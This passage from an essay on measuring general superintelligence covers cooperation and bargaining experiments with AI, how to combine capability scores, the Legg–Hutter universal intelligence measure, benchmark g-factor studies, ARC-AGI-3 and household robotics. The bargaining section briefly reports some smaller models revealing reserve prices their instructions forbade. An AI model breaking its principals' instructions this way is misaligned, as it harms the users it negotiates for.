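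The AI in that study was a voice system that the company was still improving in 2021, so its weak conversation is poor evidence of how well current models converse. The broken promises may be a more lasting problem if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, however well it speaks.

An experiment with a modern model, GPT-5.2, is more encouraging. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either the model or another person. In each round, players earn 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After every round the game has an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasts five rounds on average.

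Memory makes cooperation worthwhile here. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and defects from then on, steady cooperation earns 5 × 30 = 150 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Against a partner who never retaliates, constant defection would earn 5 × 37 = 185.

Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the difference was only marginally significant and faded in later games. People's most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, when playing with another person, and unconditional cooperation when playing with the AI. GPT-5.2 nearly always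 opened by cooperating, rarely defected first, and punished defection for longer than people did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that its predictability made further talk unnecessary.

GPT-5.2 was therefore at least as good as an ordinary human partner at sustaining cooperation. Being predictable helps in a game where both sides gain from trust, but it could be a weakness against an opponent who wants to exploit it. The participants had no way to tell each other how the AI played.

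Evidence on bargaining is thinner, because most experiments don't set machines against skilled people. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that groups of people and groups of language models, trading separately, achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people drove harder bargains and met more refusals. Because people and models didn't bargain with each other, the totals don't show which would get the larger share in a mixed negotiation. Some smaller models made a more basic mistake. As sellers in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), they revealed the lowest price they would accept, although their instructions forbade it.

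In December 2025, Anthropic ran a real market in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees over one week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out. The agents negotiated only with each other, so the results show that bargaining skill improves with the model, but not how any of the models compares with a good human haggler. A week also gave people with weaker agents little time to compare prices and change agents.

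### Does general superintelligence require social superiority?

The argument for requiring social ability is that the definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and teaching, managing, selling and negotiating are cognitive tasks that take up much of the working day. Bostrom named social skills in his 1998 definition. Social ability also matters in practice, because a machine that needs people to run its experiments, lend it money or follow its plans will achieve less if they don't cooperate, however good the plans are.

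One argument against requiring a superintelligence to have social skill is that a machine could transform the world without it, for instance by setting off Good's intelligence explosion. More importantly, some social failures are not failures of intelligence. Kleinert's participants felt less close to their partner when they thought a machine had written the same sentences, and a more intelligent machine would still have had that label. If a superintelligence had to win every contest in which the audience prefers a human, perhaps no possible mind would qualify. The same difficulty arises in tic-tac-toe, where no player can beat perfect play, and Arbital's answer was to accept optimal play.

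The second objection is a good reason to be careful about which tasks count, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement. If a machine were brilliant at science but worse than an ordinary manager at settling a dispute, calling it generally superior would hide a large gap in its abilities. A fair test would separate skill from identity, as Kleinert's experiment did by labeling both human and machine answers sometimes as human and sometimes as machine. Models already match or beat people in short written exchanges with strangers, but nobody has yet run the equivalent of the debt-collection study, comparing a current model with skilled people over a year.

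## When is superiority general?

By late 2026, machines matched strong human forecasters on short-range questions and outperformed individual people in closed exams and text debates. They probably still trailed on conditional forecasts, and they often failed at long unsupervised jobs. Deciding whether such a machine is smarter than people overall requires turning this list of strengths and weaknesses, its capability profile, into one verdict.

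In the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the American technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. If it were, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but they have no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of minds that differ from human minds but are not superior to them.

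### Better on every dimension

Even if intelligence has several dimensions, one system can be smarter overall if it dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on some. If a machine dominated the best people across prediction, knowledge, persuasion and every other dimension Kelly might list, its weighted total would be higher whatever positive weights he chose. He could then call it smarter without first deciding how much memory matters relative to tact.

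Judging dominance also requires only the order of the scores, not the sizes of the gaps between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about AI scores, uses a maths test as an example. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Most AI benchmarks have the same limitation, since they rank performance without measuring how much better one performance is than another. An average depends on the sizes of the gaps, which can depend on an arbitrary choice. If a machine answers 95% of questions correctly and a person answers 90%, the machine is 1.06 times as good by right answers and twice as good by wrong ones.

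Separately from his point about meaning, Kelly predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that industrial machines as a class outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He reasons that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

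In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a similar case using the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with limited energy does better if it uses that energy on fewer tasks.

These arguments are good reasons to expect a specialist machine to beat a generalist machine with the same resources, but weaker reasons to expect people to stay ahead at some tasks. A data centre can use far more energy on each task than a human brain. A general system can also run specialist programs, and one that passes its chess positions to Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish.

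Complete dominance is still a demanding standard, since one lasting human advantage is enough to rule it out. Decision theorists face a similar difficulty when they look for a rule for choosing actions that does best whatever the world turns out to be like. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with such a rule are "rare and uninteresting".

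### When one ability lags

Suppose we measure a machine on five abilities and divide each result by the human baseline. The ratios are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.6, so the machine exceeds the baseline on four abilities and falls well short on the fifth. Whether it is superior overall depends on how we combine the ratios.

| Way of combining the five ratios | Result |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 1.28 |
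| Average with the fifth ability counted five times | 0.98 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five, take the fifth root) | 1.19 |
| Lowest ratio only | 0.6 |

If all the abilities count equally, the machine is 28% better than people. It is worse than people if the fifth ability counts more than 4.5 times as much as each of the others.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this problem has no solution. Someone could sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight them and report that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to "Model X", but there would always be a "Model Y", about as plausible, with a very different answer. The choice of weights does affect the verdict on the machine in the table, because a reasonable person might well count one ability five times as much as another. It matters less as the fifth ratio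 approaches 1. If that ratio were 0.95, the fifth ability would need 36 times the weight of each of the others to reverse the verdict, and few people would defend that.

Average ability is a poor guide to performance on jobs where every step must succeed. Take a job with five steps. A machine that never fails at four of them but manages the fifth only one time in ten has an average success rate of 82%, yet it completes the job 10% of the time. A person who succeeds at each step 80% of the time has a lower average, 80%, but completes the job 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the machine does its four steps and the person does the fifth, they complete the job 80% of the time. The machine is very valuable in this arrangement, but the job still needs the person. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks which still require people would become bottlenecks in an otherwise automated economy, which would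 increase the pressure to automate them.

An index can penalise gaps in a system's abilities. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including planning, memory and coordination with others, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a system with nine perfect scores and one of 0.01 would have an ordinary average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of 0.63. A zero on any quality makes the index zero. The result still depends on which qualities are chosen and how they are weighted.

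### An average over every possible task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to take that choice out of human hands. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could describe a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, receives the actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, but a good player will notice if the coins are biased and change the guess.

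V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. An agent that earns 0.9 per round from the start has 90 after 100 rounds, while one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round has only 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a time limit, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards matter.

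K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight of one that takes 10. Σ means we add the weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.

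Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

The measure separates narrow from general ability quite well. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and the program earns little in others. A crude learner that records which actions have earned reward, and tries a random one 10% of the time, scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score. They thought some learning algorithms might do about as well as we do, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses.

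A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting and treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. Before each move, it considers all possible futures under the hypotheses that still fit its observations and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI maximises an average across environments, so other agents can still beat it in particular ones. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the endpoint of their continuum of intelligence.

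### The weights come back

Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test that approximates the score. Any such test samples a finite number of environments and can miss weaknesses outside the sample. Legg and Hutter compare their measure with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is worth having even though statisticians can search a sequence for patterns but never rule out every one. The comparison is a fair defence of the formula as a definition, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether Claude outscores a human.

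A more damaging problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. This does little harm to a system that only predicts, because it adds a limited number of mistakes. For a system that acts, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching languages can drastically change its behavior. A fixed number of bits is a fixed factor in the weights, and a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

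Leike and Hutter construct languages that exploit this. In one example, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it gets the maximum reward for ever or none. Every agent therefore scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. With other languages, AIXI scores close to the lowest possible, or an agent that never does anything scores close to the highest. Leike and Hutter regard these languages as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. They conclude that Hutter's own measure is "entirely subjective".

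Leike and Hutter also proved that dominance fails if every computable environment counts. If two agents ever act differently, a tester can build an environment that treats them identically up to that point, then rewards one forever and the other never. The tester can favor either agent, so no agent dominates any other, and AIXI does not even dominate an agent that never moves. Superiority on every conceivable task is therefore impossible, and people have to choose which tasks count toward the "virtually all cognitive tasks" in the definition of general superintelligence.

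Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself. They accept that simplicity is useful in algorithms, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Elementary particles combine into molecules and galaxies, and individual people into families and nations, so simple and complex things exist side by side. Their criticism is persuasive if we read the weights as a forecast of the environments an agent will meet. We could instead read them as a convention for rewarding agents that spot simple patterns, but a convention needs a different defence, and other conventions are possible.

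Genewein and colleagues mention an obvious fix: limit the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. Under a strict limit, AIXI would lose many of its mathematical guarantees. That matters little to anyone who only wants to compare machines with people, and people would still decide which tasks to include.

### Do machine abilities rise together?

If systems' abilities always rose and fell together, the weights would hardly matter, because any sensible weighting would rank the systems in the same order. Psychologists have studied this relationship between abilities in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on quite different mental tests tend to rise together and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it.

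To look for such a factor, a statistician finds one number per person that, multiplied by a fixed weight for each test, reproduces everyone's scores as closely as possible. That number would account for about a fifth of the variation in scores on five unrelated tests, and all of it if the five tests always agreed. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

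Several teams have run the same kind of analysis on language models. Ilić and Gignac made an early attempt in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses a data set called WILD. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the scores behind Epoch's general index of AI capability.

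| Study | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | WILD data set | almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Machines appear to have more general intelligence in Spearman's sense than people do, but much of the effect probably comes from comparing models released at different times. If toddlers and adults were tested together, vocabulary, arithmetic and height would all be correlated, because adults have more of each. Krakauer points out that in his data early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own finding that the typical correlation between two benchmarks' rankings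 of models is 0.73.

Krakauer therefore also analysed shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The fall suggests that the ability to sustain long chains of reasoning has begun to separate from breadth of recall. But the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to settle the matter.

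The number of factors also depends on the tests. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor that Ilić found with the three that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and attributes the conflict partly to test collections that are not diverse enough. Burnell's team had data on only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and its factors were correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. A strong single factor can mean that abilities go together, or only that the benchmarks all test much the same thing.

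Epoch AI found a second factor, weaker than the general one. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating software and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic made the five models with the highest scores on this factor, and OpenAI made the five with the lowest.

That pattern bears on why the general factor exists. One underlying ability may drive performance on every task, so that raising it improves them all, or there may be many separate abilities that developers raise together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes the Claude factor as slight evidence of separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. If there is one underlying ability, a system that had passed people on most tasks would soon pass them on the rest, whereas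 if there are many, each remaining gap would last until someone funded the work to close it.

None of the analyses in the table includes people, so they can't show where people would fall on the general factor. People may not fit on it well. Skilled outsiders do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy. Early language models had the opposite pattern, so a single scale could not describe both. A factor that ranks models well against each other can therefore be a poor way to compare them with people.

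### Uneven profiles

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the machine pattern "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can be superhuman in one field and below a child's level in another. It can also make bizarre mistakes in a field where its work is otherwise brilliant. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones is an example.

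Image classifiers give the clearest evidence that such mistakes need not come from stupidity. Engineers can make a classifier change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see, although critics took the changed answers as proof that the programs understood nothing. People have blind spots too, and a mind immune to optical illusions might find our mistakes just as ridiculous.

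The philosophers conclude from this that, in the argument over whether superintelligence has arrived, one absurd failure does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and one triumph or a high IQ score does not show that it has broad abilities. At best, IQ tests predict other abilities in people because those abilities tend to go together in humans. That correlation may not hold for a machine with a different architecture.

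This test rules out inferring superintelligence from a single proof, or its absence from a single road the system can't drive. But the test concerns what we may conclude about tasks nobody has tested. A claim of general superintelligence covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so a lasting failure at an important one counts directly against it, whether the mind that fails is strange or human-like.

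Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such failures to persist for as long as machines and brains work differently. They suggest abandoning the idea of a ladder from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and think a mix of strengths and weaknesses is far more likely than superiority in everything. Their reasoning explains why gaps should exist at any given moment, but it gives less reason to think that any particular gap will last, since developers can work on a gap once someone notices it.

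### Speed of learning as the measure

No list of tasks can be complete, so some researchers prefer to measure how a system copes with tasks that are not on the list. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), separates skills from abilities. A chess program has a skill, which its developers can produce with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two students who know no related language reach the same standard in Danish, one after 50 lessons and the other after 200, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense, although their skill is equal.

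Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues propose a goal for the whole field based on a similar idea. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the capacity to learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and to do useful things that people can't. They measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They prefer this to performance benchmarks because testing for "everything" would take an endless number of tests, and they think a definition that nobody can assess hardly counts as a definition.

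Learning speed captures something that scores hide, which was the point of LeCun's remark about teenage drivers. But it is hard to compare fairly, because learners start with different preparation. A teenager has whatever evolution supplied as well as the years of experience that LeCun's critics mentioned, and a language model has trained on a large part of the internet. Nobody knows how to convert the two kinds of preparation into a common unit. Goldfeder's definition also relies on human judgement about what is "important", just as the choice of weights did.

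Individual learning speed may also be the wrong thing to compare. Even if a machine needs a hundred times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, its developer can then copy the skill to a million machines, whereas a million people would each have to practise. The machines would need far less practice in total.

The best-known test of learning on the spot is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to succeed the puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 did well. It puts players in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by playing. At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%.

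Eight months later, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In that run, the software connecting the model to the games was adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software, the same model scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The difference between 70.3% and 100% suggests that some of what looks like learning ability comes from the software around the model, which could be a reason to discount the higher figure. But people presumably play the games in a form that suits human eyes and hands, and it may be fair to give a machine something similar. The 100% figure is the right measure of what OpenAI's system as a whole can do, while 70.3% better measures how easily the model copes with a situation that nobody has prepared for it.

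Either figure shows that current methods can learn an unfamiliar game, which was reasonable to doubt in March. The speed of the rise doesn't show what caused it. The models may have become much better learners in general, or developers may have trained them on many similar games, which would fit Epoch AI's picture of separate abilities that companies pay for one at a time. A new test built on a different principle would help distinguish these explanations if developers had no chance to prepare the first models for it. The current test also can't show how far beyond people a system has gone, because its scale stops at 100%.

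### Are people general?

Several of these proposals take humans as the model of generality, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general. They argue that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Walking and recognising faces feel easy to us and chess feels hard, while for computers the difficulty is reversed, which is known as Moravec's paradox. They even ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is any good at chess. He is superb compared with other people but weak compared with an ordinary chess program.

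Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have rejected this argument. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment that Legg and Hutter's formula describes. In their view, a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis concludes that brains are "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and under those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

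Both descriptions can be true, because being able to learn something in principle is different from being able to learn it within a lifetime. Hassabis is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general". Humans become plumbers, surgeons and composers, and if that range doesn't count as general, nothing does. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that possible tasks far outnumber the ones people can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point by listing things people can't do, such as detecting electrical fields in water and calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

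The dispute over whether human intelligence is general matters less for superintelligence than it may seem. A superintelligent machine has to surpass people only at what people do, so if our range is narrower than we think, the standard is easier to meet. But the term "general superintelligence" would then overstate the machine's range, because it could outperform us at everything we do and still be limited to the kinds of tasks humans do.

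### Driving and housework

People's advantage over machines in the range of situations they can handle is still largest in driving and housework. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but only inside areas that their operators have chosen. No company has a car that can drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could. A fleet may crash less often than people do, but the fair comparison is with people who drive the same streets at the same hours, not with the average for a country that has icy mountain roads. Such a fleet could be better than human drivers on the streets it serves, but it has no driving record on most of the roads that people use.

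Household work is further from being solved. In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Most adults can do this easily, even though the cups are in a different place in each kitchen. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel still listed reliably interpreting everyday scenes and performing feats of manual dexterity among the things that ordinary people do effortlessly but AI systems struggle with.

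As with LeCun's examples, the answer depends largely on what counts as "cognitive". Hassabis describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues read this as excluding physical tasks such as locomotion. But it would be odd to exclude all the thinking that physical tasks require. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would drop a large part of most people's mental life, and much of what AI researchers have spent decades trying to reproduce.

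An experiment could separate the mechanical part of the gap from the cognitive part. A person would operate a household robot by remote control, using only the robot's cameras and hands, and try to make the cup of coffee. If the person fails too, the robot's body is the cause, and the failure is little evidence about intelligence. If the person succeeds where the robot's own software fails, the software lacks some ability in perception, planning or control, and a claim to superiority across virtually all cognitive tasks has to account for that.
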